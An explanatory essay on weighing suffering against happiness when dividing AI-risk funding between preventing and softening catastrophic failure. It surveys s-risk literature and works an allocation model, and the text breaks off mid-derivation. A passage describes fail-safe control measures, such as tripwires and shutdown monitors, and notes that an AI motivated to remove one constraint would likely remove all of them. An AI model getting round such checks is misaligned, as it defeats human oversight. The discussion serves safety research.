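# Exchange rates between suffering and happiness in AI risk prioritization models

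## Why does the weight on suffering matter for AI risk?

AI risk prioritization is the problem of dividing limited money and research time among ways of making advanced AI less dangerous. The danger is catastrophic failure, in which an AI system far more capable than people gains lasting control over the future and steers it toward bad ends. Prevention, as used here, is work that aims to make such a failure less likely, and softening is work that aims to make the outcome less bad if failure happens anyway. A funder with a fixed budget has to choose a mix of the two, and a prioritization model is a formal attempt to find the mix that does the most good.

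Such a model needs factual estimates of how probable failure is, how far a given sum of money would lower that probability, and what a failed future would contain. It also needs a value judgment. Good futures contain happiness and some bad ones contain suffering, so anyone who compares the two kinds of work must decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. The exchange rate, written *w*, is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, once the units of both are fixed.

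Softening helps only where prevention has failed, so its appeal grows with the probability of failure. Some people close to the field now consider that probability high. Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, told the audience at his Toronto lecture that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The exchange rate matters because a catastrophe that kills everyone differs from one that fills the future with suffering.

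### Prevention and softening

Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) makes an early case for treating work on making AI failures involve less suffering as worthwhile in its own right. Gloor argues that a very good outcome requires many things to go right. The right people must build the first dominant AI, work out which values to give it, and know how to install them. They may also have to solve problems in decision theory and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. A mistake at any of these points can ruin the result, but the ruined results differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Gloor concludes that people who care most about suffering should identify the worst outcomes and work to avoid them, which might be much easier than achieving one narrowly defined good outcome. The argument relies on there being many more ways to avoid the worst outcomes than to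 achieve a very good one, and Gloor gives no cost estimates. Avoiding the worst outcomes is also only easy if people can identify them in advance.

Gloor sorts the bad outcomes into three classes:

- **Controlled AI gone bad.** The builders give the AI exactly the goals they meant to give it, and the goals are bad. They might disregard animals and digital minds, want to punish an outgroup, or hand every living person a galaxy with no rules about what goes on inside it.
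- **Near misses.** The builders know the risks and aim at good values, but get something slightly wrong. The AI might fill the universe with humanlike beings in conditions meant to be good for them, which a programming error has made miserable.
- **Uncontrolled AI.** The AI pursues goals that nobody intended. These probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, so any suffering would be a by-product. Gloor's examples are worker programs that can suffer, simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain minds, and wars between rival AIs.

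Near misses are the least intuitive of these, because getting closer to success can make the result worse. An AI built to maximize the number of happy minds, but with a mistaken definition of happiness, would create as many minds as it could, whereas an AI whose goal does not involve minds would create them only when they were useful for something else. Gloor concludes that safety researchers should solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that further progress does not lead into them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* likewise counts research into AI designs that reduce near-miss risks among the most robust targeted approaches.

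Uncontrolled AIs could also differ in how much suffering they cause. An AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in this literature, has a reason to run few simulations or worker programs, because they use resources that could go toward paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no such reason and would have vast resources to spare. Gloor therefore suggests steering away from the second kind. The reasoning is speculative throughout, and nobody knows whether software of this sort can suffer, but it suggests a way to soften the outcome even if control fails completely.

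One of Gloor's proposals for softening failure is a backup goal function. Engineers would give the AI goals in layers, with the ambitious goal on top. If the implementation of that top layer did not meet certain safety criteria, a simpler, more modest goal that is less likely to lead to a terrible outcome would take over. The backup changes what happens if the ambitious goal fails, without making that goal more likely to succeed.

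Gloor sees two difficulties. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the backup would have to trigger in the right circumstances. The second seems especially hard to ensure for near misses, because builders who have misunderstood happiness may well write the same misunderstanding into the test meant to catch it. Also, while researchers who already worry about safety are open to backups, a careless project would first need a reason to install one.

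The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. Gloor's term "fail-safe" measures also covers research on controlling whichever type of AI would fail worst. This research resembles prevention because it makes one particular failure less likely, but it counts as softening to the extent that it shifts probability from terrible failures to milder ones, since the average failure then involves less suffering.

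### How two people can agree on the facts and still disagree

The outcomes that softening targets are called suffering risks, or s-risks. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They argue that a civilization can meet a fate worse than extinction, just as a person can meet a fate worse than death. Most people accept that some fates are worse than death, and Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which a majority of severely ill hospital patients said this of relying on a feeding tube to live.

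That gives three outcomes to compare: a flourishing future, a quiet extinction that leaves neither happiness nor suffering, and a failure full of suffering. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two projects cost the same. The prevention project cuts the probability of failure from 50% to 45%, reducing the probability of both kinds of failure in proportion. The softening project leaves the probability of failure at 50% but turns half of the suffering-filled failures into quiet extinctions.

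| Outcome | Contents | Probability now | With prevention | With softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing future | 1,000 units of happiness | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Quiet extinction | nothing | 40% | 36% | 45% |
| Failure full of suffering | 100 units of suffering | 10% | 9% | 5% |

In expectation, prevention adds 50 units of happiness (5% of 1,000) and removes 1 unit of suffering (1% of 100). Softening adds no happiness and removes 5 units of suffering.

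Suppose Anna and Ben both accept every figure in the table. Anna's exchange rate is 1, so prevention is worth 50 + 1 = 51 to her and softening is worth 5. Ben's rate is 100, which makes prevention worth 50 + 100 = 150 and softening worth 500. Anna therefore funds prevention and Ben funds softening, even though they make the same predictions about AI. With these figures, the recommendation changes at a break-even rate of 12.5, where both projects are worth 62.5.

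Ben values prevention more than Anna does, because a lower probability of failure also means a lower probability of the terrible kind of failure, but he thinks the same money does more good elsewhere. The example favors prevention in one respect, because its flourishing future contains no suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that a vast population can be mostly happy and still include a small fraction whose total suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept that suffering for the sake of an even greater amount of happiness, but others would not.

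### Normative and expected ratios

David Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* gives the value judgment and the forecast separate ratios. The normative ratio, or N-ratio, is a person's exchange rate. Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 holds that reducing bad things is a hundred times as important as increasing good ones. The expected ratio, or E-ratio, is the forecast. Someone with an E-ratio of 1000:1 expects the future to contain a thousand times as much good as bad.

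The original's summary describes the N-ratio as "goods-to-bads" and the E-ratio as "bads-to-goods", but its main text reverses these descriptions. The definitions above follow its examples, which are clear. A high N-ratio means a heavy weight on suffering, and a high E-ratio means optimism.

Comparing a person's N-ratio with their E-ratio shows roughly whether they expect the future to be good overall. Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 and an E-ratio of 1000:1 expects ten times the good needed to outweigh the bad. According to Althaus, the further the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the more a person should favor work that mainly reduces extinction risk. The further the N-ratio exceeds the E-ratio, the stronger the case for reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the future without changing the probability of extinction.

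This can mislead as a rule for spending money. In the table above, the future without either project contains 500 expected units of happiness and 10 of suffering, an E-ratio of 50:1. Someone with an N-ratio of 20:1 should therefore welcome that future. Yet softening is worth 100 to this person and prevention only 70. Comparing the two ratios shows whether the future is good on balance, but the choice between projects depends on how much of that future each project can change. Althaus calls the reasoning "rather simplistic" and says that it must also account for tractability and neglectedness, among other things.

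### Four ways of giving suffering more weight

Not everyone who puts suffering first has an exchange rate. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, an essay of 2013, distinguishes four types of negative utilitarianism, the family of views on which the right act is the one with the best outcome and suffering dominates the ranking of outcomes:

- **Absolute:** only suffering counts.
- **Lexical:** happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
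- **Lexical threshold:** there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.
- **Weak:** suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can always make up for it, at a constant rate or at one that changes with the amount.

The weak view is the only one on which a model can always use a finite *w*. Ben, whose rate is 100, holds a weak view. On the absolute and lexical views, softening is the better option in the table whatever the flourishing future contains, because it leaves less expected suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian considers happiness only when two options are equal on suffering. On the threshold view, the better option depends on whether the failed future lies beyond the threshold.

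Ord describes these positions to reject all four. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* names defenders Ord leaves out, including Clark Wolf for the lexical view, Joseph Mendola for something close to the threshold view, and Jamie Mayerfeld for a weak asymmetry.

Ord also describes people who weigh happiness and suffering equally in theory but think that relieving suffering is often more effective. Anna could become one of them without changing her exchange rate. If the worst failure in the table contained more than 1,250 units of suffering instead of 100, she too would fund softening.

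### Who argues for this priority now

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Gloor's report, still works on worst-case outcomes from AI. It says on its *About us* page that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, and that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". The word "easily" makes this position compatible with a high exchange rate as well as with no finite rate.

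The center's *Summer Update 2026* describes two lines of research. One concerns malevolent personas, the hostile characters that language models can take on after training. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes these as an alignment failure of special concern for s-risks. The other concerns safe Pareto improvements, changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave every party at least as well off as before. This work is meant to keep conflicts between powerful AIs from turning catastrophic. It comes close to pure softening because it can help even when the AIs have goals that nobody wanted.

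Two recent papers apply the argument to policy. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026), the Center for Reducing Suffering warns that misuse of AI, conflict and concentrated power could increase suffering, potentially on astronomical scales, and proposes that AI governance address suffering explicitly. The proposal does not require an extreme exchange rate, since nearly every moral theory treats suffering as important. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran urge policymakers to make preventing suffering their first priority. They worry most about an AI that escapes human control but faithfully follows flawed human values, for instance by expanding factory farming. This scenario resembles Gloor's controlled AI gone bad, and better alignment techniques would not help with it.

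Even people who prioritize reducing suffering disagree about how much effort to devote to AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* weighs the possible scale of the harm against doubts about whether a small group of altruists can change the course of the technology and which interventions would help. It recommends taking AI seriously without letting it displace all other work, and lists worst-case AI safety among the highly neglected areas where more research may be worthwhile.

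## What does an exchange rate between suffering and happiness measure?

In the example above, Ben needed 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, but the example didn't define a unit. A rate of 100 is extreme if the units are hours of mild toothache and hours of bliss, but it may be low if they are hours of being burned alive and hours of pleasant conversation. Althaus makes this point in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He thinks there are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, so a claim that one matters some number of times more than the other is "imprecise" until the speaker says what they are comparing.

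Althaus gives the example of a woman named Anna (not the funder above), who would accept a minute of physical torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of it. If "many years" means ten, her ratio of happiness to suffering, measured in time, is about 5.3 million to 1 for torture. For depression it is 1 to 168, because a week has 168 hours. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 900 million. Someone who asked her only about torture would think she gave extreme priority to preventing suffering, while someone who asked only about depression would think she hardly minded it. Althaus concludes that people may need a separate rate for each pairing of a kind of suffering with a kind of happiness.

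An exchange rate also has to specify which good is weighed against suffering. Hedonistic utilitarians, who consider pleasure the most important good, would greatly value computer programs in a state of bliss, but many other people would not value them at all. Althaus therefore prefers to compare suffering with human flourishing, which includes things like friendship and virtue and ranks highly in most value systems.

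Forecasts depend on the same choice. Althaus imagines an apparent optimist, who expects a thousand times as much good as bad, and an apparent pessimist, who expects ten times as much bad as good. The two may agree on every fact about the future if the first cares about pleasure and suffering and the second is an AI that likes paperclips and dislikes spam emails.

A model of AI risk therefore needs an exchange rate for the same kinds of suffering and happiness that its futures contain. A rate that someone gave for torture cannot be applied to a failed future full of mildly frustrated worker programs.

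### Can happiness and suffering share a scale?

For a single trade, it is enough to name the things compared, but a model needs more because it adds up the happiness and suffering in whole futures. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) argues in *Measuring Happiness and Suffering* that such sums make sense only if happiness and suffering lie on one ratio scale that holds across individuals. Length has such a scale, since it has a true zero, two metres are twice as long as one, and lengths can be added.

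Suppose one person suffers at −2 and three others are each happy at +1. The total is +1. Doubling every number gives +2, so the group is still happy on balance. But if the scale for suffering has no fixed relation to the scale for happiness, someone could multiply the suffering alone by ten. The total would then fall to −17, although nobody in the group feels any different. The measurements can be rough, but adding them requires some fixed relation between the two scales.

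According to Knutsson, most economists reject this degree of measurability, and philosophers are somewhat more optimistic. One reason for doubt is that happiness and suffering may be too different to compare in amount. For example, it hardly makes sense to say that a person's close friendships are five times as large as the deception they have experienced. Another doubt applies to measuring well-being by the strength of preferences. We can infer from a person's choices which of their own preferences is stronger, but not whether their preference is stronger than someone else's, because nobody makes choices as both people.

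The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that pleasure and displeasure could share a common unit, the smallest change in either that a person can notice, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has refined the idea. Knutsson objects that someone who can tell apart twice as many shades of displeasure does not necessarily suffer twice as much and may just be more discriminating. The objection is more serious for artificial minds, because a designer could build one that detects very tiny changes and so would register an enormous number of units. Tännsjö accepts that if pleasure and displeasure are what matter, beings with a finer sensibility count for more.

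Better brain science would not settle the matter either. Before a machine could measure happiness and suffering, someone would have to calibrate it by deciding which brain process involves twice as much suffering as another involves happiness, and that comparison is what the machine was supposed to provide.

Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This would put both on one scale, but a unit on that scale would not necessarily be the same size in two different people. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, holds that pain and pleasure are incommensurable and that only pain matters morally.

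Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, takes a position between these, that exchange rates between goods and bads exist but are imprecise. A model can sometimes still produce a recommendation from an imprecise rate. In the earlier example, the recommendation changes at a rate of 12.5, so someone whose rate ranges from 2 to 10 should fund prevention, while a range of 5 to 50 produces no recommendation.

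Knutsson doubts that quantities with the required structure exist. If he is right, putting numbers on happiness and suffering is partly a way of stating one's values. He says that Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, does this openly by judging how bad some suffering is compared with some happiness, making up numbers to match, and doing the arithmetic. Knutsson thinks this may have an advantage over judging whole futures at a glance, because the total can surprise the person who calculated it. That person then has to revise either the numbers or the overall judgment.

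### When does a high rate express a different value?

In *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, Knutsson (2016) argues that without value-free units, it is hard to tell a weak negative view from one that weights happiness and suffering equally.

Suppose two people compare the suffering of a severely depressed person on the verge of suicide with the happiness of a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked toward all her life. One thinks the happiness is as great as the suffering. The other thinks it is far smaller, and that only a heroin rush, or perhaps a happiness no human has yet felt, would match the suffering. Both can sincerely say that they give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, but they disagree about which amounts are equal. According to Knutsson, that disagreement is at least partly about values.

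This undermines the division between value judgment and forecast that Althaus's two ratios rely on. In the earlier table, a failed future with 100 units of suffering and a rate of 10 leads to the same recommendation as one with 1,000 units and a rate of 1. If no fact determines how many units there are, then no fact determines how much of two funders' disagreement is about values and how much is about predictions. The recommendation is unaffected, because it depends only on the product of the rate and the amount of suffering.

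The usual labels still fit people who believe in a common scale. Jamie Mayerfeld thinks that happiness and suffering are objectively measurable and that suffering is more bad than happiness is good, so his view is asymmetric. Tännsjö also believes in measurement but counts each unit equally, so his view is symmetric. For everyone else, Knutsson suggests reading "weak negative" as a tendency to judge suffering as more severe, relative to happiness, than other people do.

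### Ord's objection to weak negative utilitarianism

Ord thinks the lack of a common scale for happiness and suffering is a problem for weak negative utilitarianism in particular. Neither has a natural unit, and he can think of only two ways to put both on one scale.

Suffering and happiness can each be measured by how morally bad or good they are. A unit of suffering is then, by definition, as bad as a unit of happiness is good, so the weak negative view becomes classical utilitarianism. They can also be measured by how much they take away from or add to a person's own well-being. This makes the view coherent, but Ord thinks it leads to absurd results. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, which would leave each person 5 units better off. At an exchange rate of 3, however, the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so a weak negative utilitarian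 ought to prevent it even though it benefits everyone.

Knutsson replies that the demand for a common unit applies equally to the symmetric view. "Equal weight" has no meaning until something determines which amounts of suffering and happiness are equal. If the amounts are measured by their moral value, equal weighting is true by definition, so that is no argument for it.

The charge that the view makes everyone worse off needs a separate answer. Ord supports it with everyday cases, such as going to the gym, sprinting for a bus to get to the theater, or watching the end of a film while very hungry. Knutsson (2016) replies that a healthy person may not suffer at all in these cases, and that any suffering may prevent more suffering later, as exercise does by warding off health problems. This answers the gym case but not the trade of 5 for 10, where Ord stipulates that the suffering is real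 and has no further benefits.

Knutsson's essay on weak negative views draws a distinction that offers a better reply to Ord. Feelings affect how well a person's life goes, and how well lives go affects how good the world is. The extra weight on suffering can enter at either step. If it enters between well-being and the value of the world, Ord's argument succeeds. If it enters between feelings and well-being, suffering is already worse for the person who has it, so a trade that makes the world worse also makes somebody's life worse, and nobody has to block a trade that benefits everyone. But this reply requires a measure of how strong feelings are that does not depend on how good or bad they are for anyone. Knutsson doubts that such a measure exists, yet defenders of a weak negative view have more need of it than his first reply suggests.

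### How one number can hide three quantities

When someone says that the worst futures are 100 times as bad as the best ones are good, the figure can combine three separate estimates:

- **Intensity:** how much stronger the suffering is, as an experience, than the happiness.
- **Moral weight:** how much more a unit of intensity counts when it is suffering.
- **Yield:** how much more suffering than happiness a given amount of energy or computing can produce.

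For futures that use the same resources, the overall figure is the product of intensity, moral weight and yield, with yield measured in hours of experience. Someone who puts intensity at 10, moral weight at 10 and yield at 1 arrives at 100, and so does someone who puts them at 1, 1 and 100. If both then learn that an hour of happiness takes the same resources to produce as an hour of suffering, the first person stays at 100, having already assumed this, while the second drops to 1.

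A prioritization model should put moral weight in the exchange rate and yield in the forecast of what each future contains. Intensity can go in either place, so it is easy to count twice. Suppose the units for the two projects in the earlier table are hours, so the flourishing future holds 1,000 hours of happiness and the failed one holds 100 hours of agony. A donor thinks that the agony is ten times as intense as the happiness and gives it extra weight only for that reason.

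| How the donor counts | Suffering in the failed future | Exchange rate | Value of prevention | Value of softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, with intensity in the rate | 100 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Units of intensity, with equal weights | 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Intensity in both places | 1,000 | 10 | 150 | 500 |

The first two rows express the same judgment in different units, and both favor prevention. The third row favors softening by more than three to one, but only because the donor multiplied by ten twice. The break-even rate also depends on the units, at 12.5 per hour of agony or 1.25 per unit of intensity. A donor who says "my rate is 10" should therefore fund prevention if the rate is per hour of agony, but softening if it is per unit of intensity.

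A donor who thinks that suffering counts double even after accounting for its intensity does not make this mistake. That donor's rate is 20 per hour or 2 per unit of intensity, and softening beats prevention 100 to 70 in either unit.

Knutsson quotes Tännsjö, who warns of the same error in a related debate about whether to give extra weight to people who are badly off. He thinks that unless well-being is a purely empirical notion, people have probably already included the extra weight when they judge how badly off someone is.

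### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap to produce?

Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) is about how much pleasure or pain a unit of energy can produce. An advanced civilization could run conscious software designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which Shulman calls hedonium, or as much pain as possible, which he calls dolorium. If it spent a substantial share of its resources on either, the resulting pleasure or pain would far exceed all the feelings of humans and animals on Earth. Shulman writes *H* for the units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and *D* for the units of pain that dolorium yields per joule. By default, he expects that *H* = *D*, because a strong pleasure should require whatever memory, reflection and links to decision-making a strong pain requires.

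In human experience, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, which may suggest that *H* and *D* are not equal. Shulman's evolutionary explanation is that a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex increases it, so natural selection made the injury feel worse than the sex feels good. A designer trying to maximize either pleasure or pain would not be under this pressure. If *H* equals *D*, a classical utilitarian can be glad that the future happens as long as the expected quantity of hedonium is moderately larger than that of dolorium.

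The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce by stimulating nerves while pleasure is hard to induce. Pleasant states might be intrinsically more orderly, and so take more resources to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage, and that artificial minds don't have to share that connection.

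That reply removes a reason to expect a difference, but it is not positive evidence of equality. Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning yet. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without defining a unit of each. He points out that *H* and *D* measure total amounts, so they could be equal even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. They also leave out the cost of designing the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

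The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether extreme happiness mirrors extreme suffering. If people act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs, there may be no pleasures beyond complete contentment, and so none to match the worst suffering.

Even equal yields would not settle the moral question. One reader told Shulman that even if *H* = *D*, he would still care more about preventing the pain. Shulman proposes to distinguish traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium, but Knutsson notes that such trades mix moral and empirical disagreements. Someone who demands ten joules of hedonium for every joule of dolorium may give pain ten times the weight, or may weight the two equally and believe that a joule produces ten times as much pain as pleasure.

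### A million to one

A discussion on the forum LessWrong of a talk by Max Daniel, published as the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), involved all three quantities. One reader argued that everyone should focus on preventing astronomical suffering because it could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely.

Paul Christiano disagreed. He guessed that such outcomes were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways of preventing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, the suffering would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on preventing it to take priority. A ratio of a million is far above that threshold, and Christiano granted that anyone who accepted that ratio should worry mainly about s-risks. But he rejected the ratio, partly because of Shulman's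 argument. He thought there was a more than 25% chance that good things can be made as efficiently as bad things, and that this would quickly undermine a million-to-one ratio, though that also depends on how one averages over uncertain rates.

The reader replied that pain alone is enough to make a future terrible, whereas a future that people would value needs much more than pleasure. Chi (2024) develops this argument in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*. Many people think that the best things in life are a complicated mixture of meaning, friendship, love and beauty, but that extreme pain is simple and very bad. If the mixture takes more computation than pain, the same energy produces less good than bad. A commenter on Chi's post added that many people want the other minds in their lives to be real, which limits how much good a utopia can get from the same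 resources. A simulated hell could be repetitive and full of fake characters and still be just as horrible.

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of life with real friendships takes 1,000 times as much computing as an hour of agony of equal moral weight. The yield ratio is then 1,000 for someone who weights happiness and suffering equally but sees little value in bare pleasure. A hedonist, who values hedonium, can keep Shulman's ratio of 1. The yield ratio therefore depends partly on what a person counts as good, as well as on engineering.

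Another commenter objected that bad things can be complex too, since hostility is the counterpart of friendship. The reply was that almost everyone agrees that one simple thing is extremely bad, but there is no equally simple thing that almost everyone agrees is as good.

A more serious difficulty is that "complex" can mean hard to specify or energy-intensive to run. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a good life might be hard to specify but take little energy to run once specified. If so, the energy argument fails. Complexity would still make good futures harder to reach, and Althaus argued in the same discussion, much as Gloor does, that this makes them less likely than terrible ones, other things being equal. That difference in likelihood should be included in a model's probabilities, and also using it to raise the exchange rate would count it twice.

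## How does the exchange rate change the best split of effort?

The earlier table compared two projects of equal cost, of which the funder had to pick one. Most funders can divide their money, and the tenth grant for a kind of work tends to achieve less than the first. The model below shows how the best division depends on the exchange rate. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs.

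### The model

The funder has a budget of one unit of effort and spends a share *x* on prevention and the rest, *y*, on softening, so *x* + *y* = 1. A successful future is worth *G*, the happiness it contains. A failed future is worth −*wF* on average, where *F* is the average suffering across all failures and the exchange rate *w* converts suffering into units of happiness. Extinction without suffering is worth zero but counts as a failure, so it is included in the average. In the earlier table, one failure in five contained 100 units of suffering and the others contained none, so *F* is 20.

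Prevention lowers the probability of failure, written *p*(*x*), and softening lowers the suffering in a failure, written *F*(*y*). The expected value of the future is then

[1 − p(x)] × G − p(x) × wF(y) = G − p(x) × [G + wF(y)]

The first *G* on the right is what the future would be worth if failure were impossible, and no split of the budget changes it. The best split is therefore the one that minimizes the expected loss:

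Expected loss = p(x) × [G + wF(y)]

The bracketed term is the loss from one failure, which is the happiness a successful future would have contained plus the weighted suffering in the failed future. Prevention makes the whole loss less likely, while softening reduces only the suffering.

The model makes two simplifying assumptions that favor clear-cut answers: a successful future contains no suffering, and no project serves both goals. However, Gloor's proposed research on controlling whichever AI would fail worst serves both to some extent.

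Economists know this problem as the choice between self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. The terms come from Ehrlich and Becker (1972). *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) uses cyberattacks as an example. Firewalls and phishing training make a break-in less likely, while backups and recovery plans limit the damage. In its simplest case, one of Chong's risk measures is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, which is also the quantity to minimize here. The AI version is unusual because *G* may make up nearly all of the loss, and softening, as defined so far, cannot reduce *G*.

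### Where the next dollar should go

A little more money for prevention lowers the expected loss at the rate

−p′(x) × [G + wF(y)]

and a little more money for softening lowers it at the rate

−p(x) × wF′(y)

where *p*′ and *F*′ are the slopes of *p* and *F*. Both slopes are negative, since effort lowers both quantities. If the best split funds both kinds of work, the two rates must be equal, because otherwise the funder could do better by moving a dollar from one to the other.

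Dividing both rates by the expected loss gives a comparison that is easier to use:

−p′/p compared with (−F′/F) × wF/(G + wF)

The left side is the percentage by which an extra dollar of prevention cuts the probability of failure. The right side is the percentage by which an extra dollar of softening cuts the suffering, multiplied by suffering's share of the total loss from failure. If suffering makes up a quarter of that loss, softening has to be four times as effective as prevention, in percentage terms, to justify spending the next dollar on it.

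The break-even rate of 12.5 in the earlier example follows from the same rule. Prevention cut the probability of failure by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, and softening cut the average suffering by half. Softening's percentage reduction was five times as large, so the projects should tie when suffering makes up one-fifth of the total harm. At a rate of 12.5, the weighted suffering is 12.5 × 20 = 250 and the lost happiness is 1,000, so suffering makes up 250 of 1,250, or one-fifth.

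The exchange rate affects the split only through suffering's share of the cost, which depends only on the ratio *wF*/*G*. Doubling *w* therefore has the same effect as doubling *F* or halving *G*. For example, a person with a rate of 1,000 might expect a successful future to contain 1,000 times as much happiness as a failed one contains suffering. That person should divide the money the same way as someone with a rate of 1 who expects the two amounts to be equal.

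The starting probability of failure may not affect the best split. A higher probability makes softening more useful, but it also makes prevention more useful if a given effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk. A high probability favors softening only if prevention then removes a smaller fraction of the risk. For example, a project that always removes 5 percentage points cuts a 50% risk by a tenth but a 90% risk by only about an eighteenth. With the earlier table's other figures unchanged, starting from a 90% risk would lower the break-even rate from 12.5 to 6.25.

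### Steady returns

Finding an actual split requires assumptions about how quickly effort pays off. Suppose first that each extra bit of effort removes the same percentage of whatever remains:

p = p₀e^(−ax) and F = F₀e^(−by)

Here *p*₀ and *F*₀ are the values before any effort, and *a* and *b* measure how effective prevention and softening are. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, spending the whole budget on prevention would cut the probability of failure by 39%, while spending it all on softening would cut the suffering by 86%.

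The percentage cuts per unit of effort are now just *a* and *b*, so the rule of the previous section says to fund softening until suffering's share of the cost has fallen to *a*/*b*. That happens when *wF*/*G* equals *a*/(*b* − *a*). Substituting *F*₀e^(−by) for *F* and solving for *y* gives the best share for softening:

y = (1/b) × ln[(b − a)wF₀/(aG)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, the best share is 1.

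If a successful future contains 1,000 times as much happiness as an unsoftened failure contains suffering (*G*/*F*₀ = 1,000), softening gets none of the budget until the exchange rate reaches about 333. It gets 55% of the budget at a rate of 1,000 and all of it at rates of about 2,460 or more.

The best split shifts from all prevention to all softening as the exchange rate rises by a factor of 7.4. Within that range, each doubling of the rate moves about 35% of the budget into softening. Changes in the rate outside that range don't affect the split. Funders with rates of 1 and 300 should both put everything into prevention, although the second gives suffering 300 times as much weight as the first. A funder with a rate of 2,500 should put everything into softening, although that rate is only about eight times the second funder's.

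The figure of 333 depends on *G*/*F*₀. If a successful future contained only ten times as much happiness as a failure contains suffering, softening would start to receive effort at an exchange rate of 3.3 and would receive the whole budget at rates of about 25 or more.

If *b* is not greater than *a*, the best split gives no effort to softening at any exchange rate. Prevention would remove at least as large a percentage of the expected suffering, and it would also save happiness, which always makes up part of the loss.

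### Is softening more effective than prevention?

The main reason to assume that *b* exceeds *a* is Gloor's argument that a very good outcome needs many things to go right, while avoiding the worst ones might not. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide adds that few people have worked on reducing s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. But the guide also says it is unclear whether reducing s-risks is more solvable than other long-term priorities. Some of the most effective measures, such as reducing political polarization, already attract people with other motives, so the work may be less neglected than it looks.

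Concrete proposals give some idea of what the money would buy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* borrows the idea of fail-safe design from engineering, where a fire suppression system limits the damage from a fire without making fires less likely. Its suggestions for AI include:

- separate neural networks that look for actions likely to cause large amounts of suffering and shut the system down if necessary;
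- a requirement to ask for human approval before creating new sentient beings;
- tripwires, which offer the AI a tempting chance to gain from extortion or from causing suffering and shut it down if it takes the bait;
- simple goals for AIs in test environments, so that one that escaped would not create astronomical suffering.

The post suggests combining many such measures in the hope that at least one will work. An AI that finds a way around one prohibition might still do something nobody wants, but its next-best plan would hopefully involve less suffering.

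An AI with a reason to remove one constraint probably has a reason to remove all of them, so the measures are unlikely to fail independently. The post identifies this as the central difficulty and says that many of its suggestions may be infeasible. Steady returns would be a reasonable assumption if the failures were independent. In that case, four measures that each removed half of the suffering left by the others would leave one-sixteenth of the original suffering.

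A common weakness of this kind would leave some of the suffering that no softening work could reduce. Suppose softening can affect only half of *F*₀, and that half still falls at the rate *b* = 2. With the other figures unchanged, softening now starts to receive money at an exchange rate of 1,000 instead of 333, and its share never passes 55%, however high the exchange rate. If softening cannot affect three-quarters of the suffering, it gets no money at any exchange rate. So softening can be very effective against the failures it was designed for and still deserve no money, if those failures account for too little of the suffering.

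### Diminishing returns

Steady returns are also optimistic in another way, because the last dollar removes as large a percentage as the first. If people fund the best projects first, the percentages should shrink. One simple way to represent this is

p = p₀/(1 + 3x) and F = F₀/(1 + 3y)

Half of the budget cuts either quantity to 40% of its starting value, and the whole budget cuts it to 25%. The first half therefore achieves four times as much reduction as the second. Prevention and softening are equally effective here, whereas softening was four times as effective in the steady-returns example.

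Write *r* for *wF*₀/*G*, the ratio that carries the exchange rate. Setting the two marginal values equal and solving gives

y = [√(r² + 5r) − r − 1]/3

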